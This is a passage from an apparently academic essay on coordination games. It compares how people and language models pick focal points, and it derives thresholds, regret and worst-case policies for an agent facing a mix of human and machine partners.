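In all these games, the players don't care which option they match on. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, also tested games in which they do. In one set, two players chose between X and Y, with X as the more salient label. In the basic version, any match paid each player 5. In the next, a match on X paid the first player 5 and the second 5.1, and a match on Y reversed these payoffs. Other versions widened the difference, up to 5 against 10. Salient labels helped players coordinate often when the payoffs were equal, but even a slight difference in payoffs removed much of this effect.

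In the game with payoffs of 5 and 5.1, the players stand to gain only 0.1 by getting their favourite, while a mismatch pays nothing. But this small difference gives them a reason to choose other than the label. The first player prefers Y and the second prefers X, so they fail to match if both choose their favourite. They also fail if both give way, each expecting the other to insist, because the first then chooses X and the second Y. They match only if exactly one gives way. They would have matched on X if both had ignored the difference and followed the label.

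van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, repeated the games with 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg. The students played in teams of two. Before the team decided, each member sent the other a suggestion and the reasons for it, which gave the researchers a record of how people were thinking. Again, coordination was high in the X and Y games with equal payoffs and often failed when the payoffs differed. With equal payoffs, many messages started from the labels and looked for a choice that would suit both teams. With unequal payoffs, most messages discussed the money, and usually assumed that the other team would be tempted by its own higher payoff. In the game with 5 and 5.1, the difference was worth about four euro cents.

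In the replication's second set of games, players chose one of three slices of a pie. They again coordinated somewhat better when payoffs were equal, but the detailed results matched the original ones less closely than in the first set. The effect of payoff differences therefore seems real, though its size depends on how the game is presented.

These conflicts of interest do not arise with the 0.9 lever, which pays both players the same. One of the pie games closely resembles the lever choice. Two slices paid each player 6, and the third, which had a different colour and position, paid each player 5. Two players who chose at random between the better slices would earn 3 each on average, while two who both chose the third would earn 5 each. One student recommended the third slice because it was distinct. Another dismissed it as unattractive and recommended the first slice on the list, reasoning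 that people prefer the first option they see.

Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, studied games with the same structure, in which players could match in two interchangeable ways or in a third way that was always the best choice for players who reasoned as a team. People were less likely to reason as a team when the third option paid less than the other two, as the 0.9 lever does. A person may well be drawn to a lever that pays 1, so an agent can't assume that a human partner will recognise and choose a distinguished option just because that would be the best plan for both.

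### When people know the partner is a machine

The experiments so far paired people with people. A person trying to match a machine may choose differently, because the focal point depends on what they expect the partner to find obvious.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, tested this as part of a large online experiment. Participants chose one of five planets (Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars or Saturn). Each player received 5 units of experimental money if their choices matched and 2 if they didn't. Some participants made two choices, one for when their human partner chose and one for when ChatGPT chose for the partner, who received the money either way.

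Earth was the most common choice, and so the focal point, with both kinds of partner, though fewer people chose it for ChatGPT (60%) than for a person (69%). In the narrower preregistered comparison, the shares were 57% and 64%. An agent that always chose Earth would still match three times as often as one that chose a planet at random.

Dvorak and colleagues calculate that the change lowered expected payoffs by 8.7%, but that figure comes from simulated pairs of people who both believe they are facing ChatGPT. For an agent that always chooses Earth, the expected payoff would fall from 4.07 to 3.80, or about 7%. The loss is limited because players still earn 2 units when they mismatch. If a mismatch paid nothing, as in the lever game, the payoff would fall by 13%, the same proportion as the fall from 69% to 60%.

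People may have expected ChatGPT to choose less predictably than a person, or just differently. In a separate test, raters saw one decision by a person and one by ChatGPT and had to say which was which. For the planets, they were right less than half the time, so they seem to have had a definite but mistaken idea of what ChatGPT would choose.

Other participants didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was making their partner's decision. They behaved much as they did with a known human partner, even though they expected many people to hand their decisions to ChatGPT. What people are told about an agent can therefore change how well it coordinates with them, even if the agent doesn't change.

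The program was the 30 January 2023 version of ChatGPT, and people's expectations of AI may have changed considerably since then. Nearly half of the participants had already used ChatGPT, though, and this experience did not significantly reduce the losses across the experiment's five games. Participants who found the program's decisions harder to predict lost more. The journal version, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), also reports that coordination fell when ChatGPT took over the partner's decision.

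## Which labels artificial partners respond to

Other-play prepares an agent for partners that can't use labels, but some artificial partners do use them, so it helps to distinguish invariant agents, self-play agents and language models. A language model learns from human-written text what stands out, so it may choose a lever because of its name.

Labels don't help a player coordinate with an invariant agent, and they hardly help with a self-play agent. Anyone who has watched a self-play agent can predict which lever it will pull, but if training runs settle on all ten equal levers equally often, a stranger matches it only one time in ten. Following labels could help a lot with language models, but the gain depends on whether the models agree with each other and whether they agree with people.

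### How often language models match each other

Ballestero and colleagues gave 301 people in the United States and 16 language models the same 12 open questions, which asked for things such as a city, a colour, a disease or a month. The experiment had picking and matching treatments, and a diverging treatment in which the answer had to differ from a partner's. Each person took part in one treatment for a $1 fee and could earn a $1 bonus. Each model answered every question 50 times per treatment, with no memory of its earlier answers. In the matching and diverging treatments, the models were told about a reward and that their partner was another language model.

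| Treatment | Agreement between two people | Agreement between two copies of a model | Agreement across all pairs of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Diverging | 4% | 27% | 8% |

These models respond to labels. In the matching treatment, 51% of their answers were January, whereas an agent that ignored labels would name each month equally often and match its copy one time in twelve. In all three treatments, each of the 16 models agreed with its own copy more often than people agreed with each other.

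The models also changed their answers when they had a reason to match. The number 1 made up 6% of their answers when they were picking and 79% when they were matching, a jump similar to the one Mehta and colleagues found among people. The rise in overall agreement from 58% to 72% probably understates this effect, because only the matching and diverging prompts included an instruction to think thoroughly. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction to the picking prompt, agreement between copies fell to 45% for the 14 models that were still available.

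Individual models differed widely from these averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with its copy 61% of the time when picking and 85% when matching. A small DeepSeek model agreed with its copy only 40% of the time when matching. Gemma 3 agreed with its copy 92% of the time in both treatments, and still did so 93% of the time when the prompt rewarded different answers.

Telling a model who its partner was made little difference. In the matching treatment, agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points when models were told that the partner was using an identical copy of the model. It rose by 0.9 points when they were told that the partner was a person, but that rise could be due to chance. The models mentioned the partner's identity in their written reasoning, so they had not overlooked it.

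However, these figures compare two runs of the same model under the same prompt. If a model switched from its usual answer to always giving the one most popular with people, it could still agree with its copy just as often. The result shows that models remain consistent when they expect a human partner, but not that they would choose the same answer as that partner.

### How often a model would match a person

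Neither Ballestero and colleagues nor Aharon and colleagues report how often a person and a model give the same answer to a matching question. Ballestero and colleagues do list the most common answers from each group. When trying to match, people and models had the same most common answer on four of the 12 topics. Those answers were blue, rose, pizza and honesty.

| Topic | People's top answer | Models' top answer | People who gave the models' top answer |
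|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete | Michael Jordan, 28% | LeBron James, 37% | 21% |
| Car maker | Ford, 47% | Toyota, 98% | 23% |
| City | New York, 50% | Paris, 53% | 23% |
| Disease | Cancer, 51% | Influenza, 33% | 5% |
| Shape | Square, 49% | Circle, 63% | 23% |
| Letter | A, 73% | E, 50% | 6% |
| Month | November, 36% | January, 51% | 29% |
| Positive number | 2, 33% | 1, 79% | 22% |

Some of these differences reflect the people's circumstances. They all lived in the United States, which may explain why they chose Ford and New York. They answered on 24 November 2025, and many probably chose November because it was the current month. The models' prompt did not mention a date or a country.

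If a person gives answer j with probability sⱼ and a model gives it with probability tⱼ, they match with probability

s₁t₁ + s₂t₂ + … .

Applying this to the listed answers and averaging over the 12 topics gives about 30%. By this estimate, a person would match a randomly chosen model about as often as they would match another person, but two models would match each other far more often. The estimate is rough because it leaves out rare answers. It also assumes that people and models would answer as they did in the experiment, where people tried to match people and models tried to match models.

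An agent that knows both sets of answers can do better with either group, but not with both at once. If it always gives people's top answer, it matches people 49% of the time and models about 36%. If it always gives the models' top answer, it matches models 64% of the time and people 31%. Although language models learned what is salient from human text, an agent that treats them as people would match them much less often than it could.

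### Choosing from a list

On open questions, people and models can both answer with famous examples, such as the rose. Aharon and colleagues studied closed lists, using questions that Bardsley and colleagues had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They tested more than 20 models, and their main analysis pools seven from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

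When the goal was to match, the pooled models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, partly because the pool combined models that favour different options. In Nottingham, people scored 2.18 on a scale where random choice scores 1. Among themselves, the Llama models scored 2.50 and the Qwen models 2.14.

People and models differed most on three Nottingham questions. One asked for a choice among five times of the week. Most people who were trying to match chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Another offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida, but the models nearly always chose whichever option came first. The third offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. People overwhelmingly chose money, while the models most often chose chocolate.

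Position in a list is a poor label to rely on when the partner may see a different order. Extra reasoning did not stop models from relying on it. GPT-oss-120B often wrote long justifications and then chose the first option in a shuffled list. Models could also use a distinction that few people would notice. From the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime number, whereas most people who were guessing a partner's choice picked 2000.

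Aharon and colleagues also used another model, GPT-5.2, to classify the options by what made them stand out. In Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B mostly chose options classed as central, such as the middle of a range. People chose central options too, but they often chose extreme or unique ones as well. These classifications depend on GPT-5.2's judgement, so they are weaker evidence than the choices themselves.

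Asking for culturally relevant answers helped the models agree. The prompt said that the model and its partner were both from Nottingham and asked what a person from there would like to do or have. With this prompt, the pooled models agreed with each other at least as often as people did. On the question about times of the week, they chose Saturday night almost every time and scored 4.74 out of 5. The prompt did not help on the question with Florida, and it sometimes led GPT-oss-120B to answer from obscure local knowledge. When it reasoned at length, for example, it often chose 1978, the year Nottingham's football club won the league.

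A high agreement rate among models doesn't mean they agree with people. In another test, the prompt asked for the option most unlike the others. With that prompt, the models scored 2.86 on the question with Florida, almost the same as the 2.88 people had scored. But nearly all the models chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States, while people had favoured Florida. A model paired with a person would therefore usually fail to match, even though two models or two people would often succeed.

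Aharon and colleagues come closest to measuring this in a test that mixed people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B. With the basic prompt, mixing lowered the matching score from 1.85 to about 1.3 in Amsterdam and from 2.18 to about 1.3 in Nottingham. Suppose that half the answers in the mixture came from people. Two answers drawn at random then come from a person and a model half the time, from two people a quarter of the time and from two models a quarter of the time, so

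mixed score = ¼ × people's score + ¼ × model's score + ½ × person–model score.

The model's own score can't be much below 1, the value for random choice. The person–model score is therefore at most about 1.2 in Amsterdam and 1.0 in Nottingham, so this model and a person matched hardly more often than they would by choosing at random. With the cultural prompt, mixing lowered the score by only 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham. This is encouraging, but the mixed score also rises when the model agrees more with itself, even if it matches people no more often.

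People and models coordinated much better in a bargaining game played on a board. Discs of different values lie on a 9-by-9 grid, along with one square for each player. Each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree on a disc, the player they chose receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. An easy rule is to assign each disc to the player whose square is nearer, even though a disc's position doesn't affect its value.

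Aharon and colleagues paired models with students' recorded choices in this game. GPT-oss-120B and a student together earned about 61 points over the ten boards, compared with 51 for two students. The smaller GPT-oss-20B and a student earned 47. A program that always followed the nearness rule earned 66 with a student when it played the same side as the models. People and at least one model evidently interpret distance as a label in much the same way.

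### When labels compete with payoffs

Labels can also draw an agent away from an option that the payoffs single out. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this with small games in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. Some agents were language models that chose each move after reading a description of the game. Others, called code agents, wrote a program for both roles before play began. In the prompts, the researchers explained cross-play and asked for a high cross-play score.

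| Game | Average score of a program with itself | Average score of programs from different models | Best score for invariant agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | −0.51 | 5 |
| Tiny Hanabi with two equally good codes | 9.87 | 9.53 | 8 |
| Original Tiny Hanabi | 9.48 | 6.48 | 10 |

Cat and Dog is nearly the same as Muglich and colleagues' game with the light, but a correct guess earns 10 for either animal. Removing the wall between Alice and Bob therefore gives a safe total of 5.

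Most programs used the light, but they assigned it different meanings. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so a lit bulb meant a cat. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so a dark bulb meant a cat. Alphabetical order also depends on the language. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

When programs were paired with others written by the same model, their scores varied greatly by model. Programs written by Gemini 3 Pro always understood each other and scored 10, while those written by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.5. These averages come from only three pairings per model, but they show that it is risky to assume programs from the same model will share conventions.

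Models that chose each move directly had similar trouble. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of trials. When the prompt said that its partner was an identical instance, it removed the wall in only about 5% of trials. In the other trials it turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. Hayler and colleagues suggest that the models lack a consistent idea of the natural code but act as if they had one.

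Among newer models, more reasoning raised the rate at which Claude Opus 5 removed the wall from 0% to 74%, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 11%. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed it without a special prompt. A shared written rule against arbitrary codes also leads most agents to the safe choice.

In Tiny Hanabi, shared labels clearly helped in one version and hurt in the other. Each player receives card 1 or card 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second sees that choice before making their own. The reward depends on both cards and both choices. The first player can use A and C to signal which card they hold, or choose B, which needs no code.

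Hayler and colleagues changed the payoffs in one version so that two opposite codes both earn 10. Agents that ignore labels can't tell which code a stranger will use, so they choose B and earn 8. The programs mostly followed alphabetical and numerical order, using A for card 1 and C for card 2. This convention let programs from different models score 9.53 together, about 1.5 more than agents that ignore labels would earn.

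In the original version, the payoffs favour the opposite code, A for card 2 and C for card 1. It is the only code that always earns 10, so agents can find it without using labels. Some programs found it, but others still followed alphabetical order, and the average score between models fell to 6.48. Following alphabetical order lost them about 3.5 points here, after gaining them 1.5 in the other version.

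The same conflict arises in a lever game. One lever pays 1.01, more than any other, and a big red arrow points at a different lever. The 1.01 lever is a distinguished option, so an invariant agent can find it, while the arrow is only a label. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs that followed the arrow in all six runs. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, and the other models alternated between the two. Programs from Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could therefore coordinate with their own copies but fail to coordinate with each other.

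If the lever with the arrow pays 1, the other pays 1.01, and each partner pulls one of the two, an agent does better by following the arrow when more than 1.01/2.01, or about 50.2%, of its partners do the same. The extra 0.01 barely matters, so the agent mainly needs to know which lever most of its partners pull.

These failures are specific to particular models and set-ups. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* describes programs, some written by a newer model, that coordinate far better in much more complicated games.

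### What a designer must measure

To choose between labels and payoffs, a designer needs to know how likely each type of partner is to pick each option. Partners of the same type may agree with each other but not with another type, as with the models that chose Ontario and the people who chose Florida. For an invariant agent, the designer can work out these probabilities from the payoffs if only one policy is best. For self-play agents, the designer needs results from many training runs, since each agent learns only its own convention.

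Each language model needs to be measured separately, with the wording, language and order of options it will be given in use. The models should be asked to match a partner's choice, because they may favour different labels when asked only to pick one. The letter E was their most common answer when matching, but only their fifth most common when picking. If the partner is a person, the people in the sample should know whether they are dealing with a machine, because this can also change their choices.

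The measurements don't have to be very precise. In the earlier lever example, 40% of people pulled the most popular lever and 35% the next. The difference between the two observed shares, in a sample of n people, has a standard error of

√[(0.40 + 0.35 − 0.05²)/n].

The designer would need about 1,200 answers for the true gap of 0.05 to be twice this standard error. With 50 answers, the wrong lever could easily look better, but the loss from choosing it would be only 0.05. Missing a difference like the one between Ford and Toyota would lead to a much larger loss, but even a small sample would show which to choose, because 98% of answers from the models trying to match were Toyota and 2% were Ford.

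## The best policy for a given share of human partners

Once a designer has estimated how often people and machines pull each lever, they can calculate the best policy. Hu and colleagues noted that if an agent could accurately predict what people will do, coordinating with them would reduce to learning a best response. The same is true of a mixed population, provided that the partners' behaviour is fixed and doesn't depend on the agent's policy. This assumption is reasonable for one new agent joining a large population, but not for developers who all choose a rule at once. The calculation also assumes that the agent meets each partner once and can't tell whether a partner is human or artificial.

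### Calculating the price of invariance

Let H(π) be the expected payoff of policy π with a person and M(π) its expected payoff with a machine. If the next partner is a person with probability p, the policy earns

V(π) = p × H(π) + (1 − p) × M(π).

The loss from invariance is the highest V(π) of any policy minus the highest V(π) of any invariant policy. It can't be negative, because an unrestricted agent can also choose an invariant policy.

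In a lever game, let rⱼ be the payoff for matching on lever j, and let hⱼ and mⱼ be the shares of people and machines that pull it. An agent that always pulls lever j earns

Vⱼ = rⱼ × [p × hⱼ + (1 − p) × mⱼ].

An unrestricted agent pulls the lever with the highest Vⱼ. An invariant agent must treat interchangeable levers alike, so it earns only the average Vⱼ of whichever group it chooses from. It therefore loses the difference between the highest Vⱼ of any single lever and the highest group average. This loss is zero whenever the best lever is a distinguished option, because that lever forms a group of its own.

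Suppose first that all n levers pay 1 and that machines choose uniformly. Every lever then matches a machine with probability 1/n. If a share s of people pull the most salient lever, an agent that always pulls it earns ps + (1 − p)/n, while an invariant agent earns 1/n. The price is

p × (s − 1/n).

With ten levers and s = 0.4, ignoring labels lowers the agent's average payoff by 0.03 if one partner in ten is a person and by 0.15 if half are. With these machines, an agent that follows human salience earns as much as one that chooses at random, so following human salience is the best policy however rare people are. It also carries little risk. If the designer picks a lever that no person ever pulls, the agent earns only p/n less than it would by choosing at random.

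### One red lever

A conflict arises when machines reliably pull some other lever. In the game where nine levers pay 1 and one pays 0.9, suppose one of the nine is painted red. The paint is only a label, so invariant machines still can't tell the red lever from the other eight that pay 1, and they pull the 0.9 lever every time.

Let v be the payoff of the distinguished lever, here 0.9. Let s be the share of people who pull the red lever and u the share who pull the distinguished one. An agent that always pulls the red lever earns ps, since it matches only people. An agent that always pulls the distinguished lever earns v with every machine and with a share u of people, for a total of v(1 − p + pu). The red lever is better when

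ps > v(1 − p + pu),

which rearranges to

p > v / (v + s − vu).

Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of people pull the red lever, 20% pull the 0.9 lever, and the remaining 20% spread evenly over the other eight. The threshold is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6 − 0.18), or about 0.68.

| Share of people (p) | Always the red lever | Always the 0.9 lever | Random choice among the nine | Price of invariance |
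|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.540 | 0.044 | 0 |
| 0.68 | 0.409 | 0.409 | 0.061 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.480 | 0.324 | 0.071 | 0.156 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.180 | 0.089 | 0.420 |

The threshold is well above one half because switching to the red lever gains less with a person than it loses with a machine. Switching raises the expected payoff with a person from 0.18 to 0.6, a gain of 0.42, but loses a guaranteed 0.9 with a machine. People must therefore outnumber machines by more than two to one for switching to be the better policy. Above the threshold, the expected benefit of switching rises by 0.0132 for each additional percentage point of people.

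The payoff lost by ignoring labels depends on which invariant policy is best, and one alternative to the 0.9 lever is to choose at random among the nine full-value levers. Random choice matches a person with probability (1 − u)/9, about 0.089, and never matches an invariant machine. The 0.9 lever earns more at every p, and any mixture of the two policies earns an amount in between. If people never pulled the 0.9 lever, random choice would be the better invariant policy once people made up more than 89% of partners, and the loss at p = 1 would be 0.6 − 0.11 = 0.49.

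The threshold is highest when every person pulls the red lever, at 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. Below that share of people, an agent among invariant machines does best by ignoring the paint, so uncertainty about s does not affect the choice.

The share u is harder to guess. Faillo and colleagues gave 126 students in Trento a game with two options worth 10 euros and one worth 9. Significantly fewer than a third chose the option worth 9. Bardsley and colleagues had used similar games with four options worth 10 and one worth 9. According to Faillo and colleagues, large majorities in Amsterdam chose the 9, while people in Nottingham chose all five options about equally often.

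If 70% of people pulled the 0.9 lever and 20% pulled the red one, the 0.9 lever would earn 0.63 on average with a human partner and the red lever 0.2. Ignoring labels would then not lower the expected payoff at any p. The red lever can be the best choice only if s > vu. But none of these experiments painted one of the better options, and painting one might well draw people away from the 9.

The test is stricter for two players who must find a rule that is good for both. Faillo and colleagues calculate that following a label would beat agreeing on the 9 only if each player identified the same option as more salient at least 95% of the time. But a single agent facing a fixed population doesn't need people to have found a good rule. If 60% of them pull the red lever, the agent can benefit from that, even though people would have done better together on the 0.9 lever.

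### Machines that also follow labels

If the machines are language models, some of them may pull the red lever as well. Let a be the share of machines that pull the red lever and b the share that pull the distinguished one. Comparing the two levers as before gives the threshold

p = (vb − a) / (vb − a + s − vu),

provided that s > vu. Invariant machines have a = 0 and b = 1, which gives the earlier formula. If a is at least vb, the red lever is at least as good with machines as well, so the agent should pull it at any p.

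Suppose, again for illustration, that 90% of the models pull the red lever, 5% pull the 0.9 lever and 5% pull others. The red lever then earns 0.9 with a model and 0.6 with a person. Ignoring labels now reduces earnings most when every partner is a model. The best invariant policy in that case is to choose at random among the nine full-value levers, which earns about 0.11, or 0.79 less than the red lever. When every partner is a person, the loss is 0.42, as before.

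A real population of machines may contain both invariant agents and language models. If a quarter of the machines are models of this kind and the rest are invariant, the threshold falls from 0.68 to 0.52. Once models make up slightly more than half of the machines, the threshold disappears and the red lever is best at any p.

Models may instead favour a label that few people choose or, as Aharon and colleagues warn, differ from one another. For the first case, suppose another full-value lever in the example is painted blue, and 90% of the models pull it, while 5% pull the red lever and 5% the 0.9 lever. Only 2.5% of people pull the blue lever. The agent should then pull the blue lever when p is below about 0.60 and the red lever when it is above. For the second case, suppose the 90% split evenly between a blue and a green lever. The threshold drops to 0.41, because pulling the blue lever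 now matches only 45% of the models.

| Machines in the population | Best choice when people are rare | Share of people above which red is best | Price of invariance at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant agents | 0.9 lever | 0.68 | 0 |
| Models that mostly choose red | Red lever | None: red is always best | 0.64 |
| Models that mostly choose blue | Blue lever | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Models split between blue and green | Blue or green lever | 0.41 | 0.21 |

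With models that prefer blue, the loss from ignoring labels never falls to zero. It is smallest at the threshold, where it is about 0.25, because an agent that follows one of the two labels still does much better than one that follows neither. Disagreement between people and models is therefore not a reason to ignore labels. The designer has to choose which label to follow, and ignoring labels is better only if enough of the machines ignore them too.

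The answers that Ballestero and colleagues collected give a sense of how much real thresholds could vary. When trying to match, 84% of people and 95% of models named the rose as their flower, so an agent should say "rose" at any p. Where the favourites differ and the agent can choose either one, the same comparison gives these thresholds:

| Topic | People's top answer (people, models) | Models' top answer (people, models) | Share of people above which people's answer is best |
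|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | A (73%, 46%) | E (6%, 50%) | 0.06 |
| Disease | Cancer (51%, 16%) | Influenza (5%, 33%) | 0.27 |
| City | New York (50%, 27%) | Paris (23%, 53%) | 0.49 |
| Shape | Square (49%, 21%) | Circle (23%, 63%) | 0.62 |
| Car maker | Ford (47%, 2%) | Toyota (23%, 98%) | 0.80 |

Models choose E slightly more often than A, but people choose A far more often than E. An agent should therefore say "A" unless almost all its partners are models. For cars, Toyota is the best choice even when 75% of partners are people, because nearly all the models and almost a quarter of the people choose it. These thresholds are rough guides, because neither group was trying to match the other.

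### Why randomising doesn't help when p is known

Near the threshold, it may seem sensible to hedge by pulling the red lever some of the time. But if the agent pulls it with probability x and the 0.9 lever otherwise, its expected payoff is

x × (payoff of red) + (1 − x) × (payoff of the 0.9 lever).

A mix's expected payoff is a weighted average of the two policies' payoffs, so it can't exceed the larger one. At p = 0.8, an even mix earns 0.402, which is less than the 0.48 from always pulling the red lever. At the threshold, every mix earns 0.409, the same as either policy alone.

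Uncertainty about p doesn't change this if the designer can put probabilities on its possible values and wants the highest average payoff. Each lever's payoff is linear in p, so only the expected value of p matters. A designer who considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely should act as if p were 0.5. If the machines are invariant, the agent should then always pull the 0.9 lever, for an average payoff of 0.54.

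### Choosing without knowing p

A designer who has no basis for such probabilities might instead try to limit the agent's regret, which is the difference between what the best policy would have earned at the true p and what the chosen policy earns. A policy's largest regret is its highest regret over all values of p.

Return to the invariant machines and let x be the probability of pulling the red lever. If every partner is a machine, the best policy earns 0.9 and the agent earns 0.9(1 − x), so its regret is 0.9x. If every partner is a person, the best policy earns 0.6 and the agent earns 0.6x + 0.18(1 − x), so its regret is 0.42(1 − x). Regret is lower at every value of p in between than at one or other of these extremes. Raising x lowers one extreme and raises the other, so the largest regret is smallest where they are equal:

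0.9x = 0.42(1 − x), which gives x = 0.42/1.32 ≈ 0.32.

The largest regret is then about 0.29, compared with 0.42 for always pulling the 0.9 lever and 0.9 for always pulling the red one. No policy can do better. Suppose there is a 0.68 probability that the population is all people and a 0.32 probability that it is all machines. Always pulling the red lever then has an average regret of 0.32 × 0.9, and always pulling the 0.9 lever has an average regret of 0.68 × 0.42. Both are about 0.29, and the remaining levers do worse. Since no policy can bring the average below 0.29, none can keep its regret below that in both cases.

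Another option is to maximise the worst payoff. With x = 0.55, the agent earns 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.18 × 0.45 with people and 0.9 × 0.45 with machines, both of which are about 0.41. Its payoff is therefore about the same at every p, even if the population differs from what was expected.

| Policy among invariant machines and people | Average payoff if p = 0.5 | Worst payoff at any p | Largest regret at any p |
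|---|---|---|---|
| Always the 0.9 lever | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Red with probability 0.32, otherwise 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Red with probability 0.55, otherwise 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Always the red lever | 0.30 | 0 | 0.90 |

Both mixed policies follow a label some of the time, so neither is invariant. The best invariant policy by either standard is to always pull the 0.9 lever.

### Average payoff, worst case or regret

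Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) compared these aims for agents working with unfamiliar teammates in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*. They recommend maximising the worst payoff when results below some level are unacceptable, as in surgery. Minimising the largest regret avoids choices that turn out much worse than the best available with the same partner. Maximising the average payoff makes sense when the designer trusts the estimate of p and the agent will play often enough for good and bad encounters to even out.

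An agent that maximises its worst payoff may choose its policy mainly to suit a partner with whom no policy does well. Suppose that the population might consist entirely of self-play agents, with whom the red lever earns 0.11, the most that any policy can, and the 0.9 lever earns nothing. The agent then pulls the red lever 89% of the time, which secures about 0.1 with self-play agents but lowers its payoff with invariant machines from 0.41 to 0.1. The policy that minimises the largest regret doesn't change, because no policy's regret with self-play agents can exceed 0.11.

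Villin and colleagues also note an extreme case in which some partners make every policy score equally badly. The worst payoff is then the same whatever the agent does, so the designer can't use it to choose a policy. Regret with such partners is zero, so they don't affect a comparison based on regret. But regret takes more work to calculate, because the designer needs the best response to every possible partner.

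*ROTATE* (2025), a method for training agents to work with unknown teammates, uses a similar argument. When the set of partners and their probabilities are fixed, maximising the average payoff is the same as minimising the average regret, because the best possible payoff with each partner doesn't depend on the agent's policy. When the partners and their probabilities are unknown, *ROTATE* minimises the worst-case regret over competent teammates only.

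To measure the trade-offs, Villin and colleagues trained agents on three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players get 4 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The agents faced copies of themselves and nine fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move.

| What the training aimed for | Average payoff | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
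|---|---|---|---|
| High average payoff | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| High worst payoff | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Small largest regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |

Each agent did best on its own measure. The one trained for the worst case mostly defected, because a partner who always defects was the worst it could meet. It had so little practice with cooperative partners that it didn't learn how to respond to them. Its largest regret was 9, the difference in payoff between three rounds of mutual cooperation and three of mutual defection. The agent trained to limit regret gave up only 0.31 of the average payoff, and its largest regret was much smaller.

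In a cooking game with new partners, however, the agents trained for the worst case also had the highest average score, 195.7, compared with 151.4 for those trained for a high average. They also led with the training partners, by 266.9 to 209.7. No agent can beat a perfectly optimised one on the average it was trained to maximise, so the lead with the training partners must have come from the training process. More practice with difficult partners may have taught the agents more. That is a good reason to vary the partner mix when training on a complex task, but not in the lever game, where the best policy can be calculated directly. All the partners in these experiments were computer programs, so the results do not show which aim works best with people.

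### When failures have different costs

So far, a mismatch has paid zero with either kind of partner. A failure with a person may do more harm, for example if an autonomous vehicle and a pedestrian misread each other. Let a mismatch cost c with a person and d with a machine. Among invariant machines, switching from the distinguished lever to the red one now gains s − vu + c(s − u) with a person and loses v + d with a machine, so the threshold becomes

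p = (v + d) / [v + d + s − vu + c(s − u)].

With the illustrative shares, a penalty of 1 for failing with a person lowers the threshold from 0.68 to 0.52. The same penalty for failing with a machine raises it to 0.82. The effects are unequal because switching from the 0.9 lever to the red one lowers the failure rate with people only from 80% to 40%, but raises the failure rate with invariant machines from zero to 100%.

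If the penalty for failure is 1 with either kind of partner, the threshold is 0.70, slightly higher than with no penalties. For the agent to follow people as soon as they are in the majority, the penalty must be 1.2 with a person and zero with a machine. Switching levers then matters equally with either kind of partner, so an agent that wants to minimize its largest regret should pull each lever half the time. If the penalty with a person is 5, the red lever is best once people make up 27% of partners. It still fails with four people in ten, but no choice of lever can lower that number.

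## Recognising the partner and adapting during play

The thresholds in the last section apply to an agent that can't tell people from machines. An agent that can tell them apart could pull the red lever with people and the 0.9 lever with machines. It might recognise its partner before the first move, or work it out from how the partner plays.

### What it is worth to know the partner's type

In the red-lever game with invariant machines, if half the partners are people, the best single choice is the 0.9 lever, which earns 0.54 on average. An agent that always knows its partner's type earns 0.6 with people and 0.9 with machines, or 0.75 on average, so knowing the type adds 0.21 per meeting.

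With other partner mixes, the value of knowing the partner's type depends on which lever the agent would pull without knowing it. If the share of people among partners, p, is below 68%, the agent would pull the 0.9 lever, and knowing the type adds 0.42 to its payoff with each person, or 0.42p on average. Above 68%, it would pull the red lever, and knowing the type adds 0.9(1 − p) on average. The value peaks at about 0.29 at the threshold and falls to zero when all partners are of one type.

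Real signals are imperfect. Suppose that a signal is right with probability a for either type, and that the agent follows it. With p = 0.5, the agent earns

0.5 × [0.6a + 0.18(1 − a)] + 0.5 × 0.9a = 0.66a + 0.09.

This is more than 0.54 once a exceeds 0.45/0.66, or about 0.68. This threshold equals the one for the share of people because, with equal numbers of each type, a "person" signal is correct with probability a. The agent should pull the red lever only when it is more than 68% sure that its partner is a person.

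A signal needs to be more accurate when people are rare. If one partner in ten is a person and the signal is right 90% of the time, half the partners it identifies as people are machines, so the agent should ignore it. The signal would have to be right about 95% of the time to be worth following.

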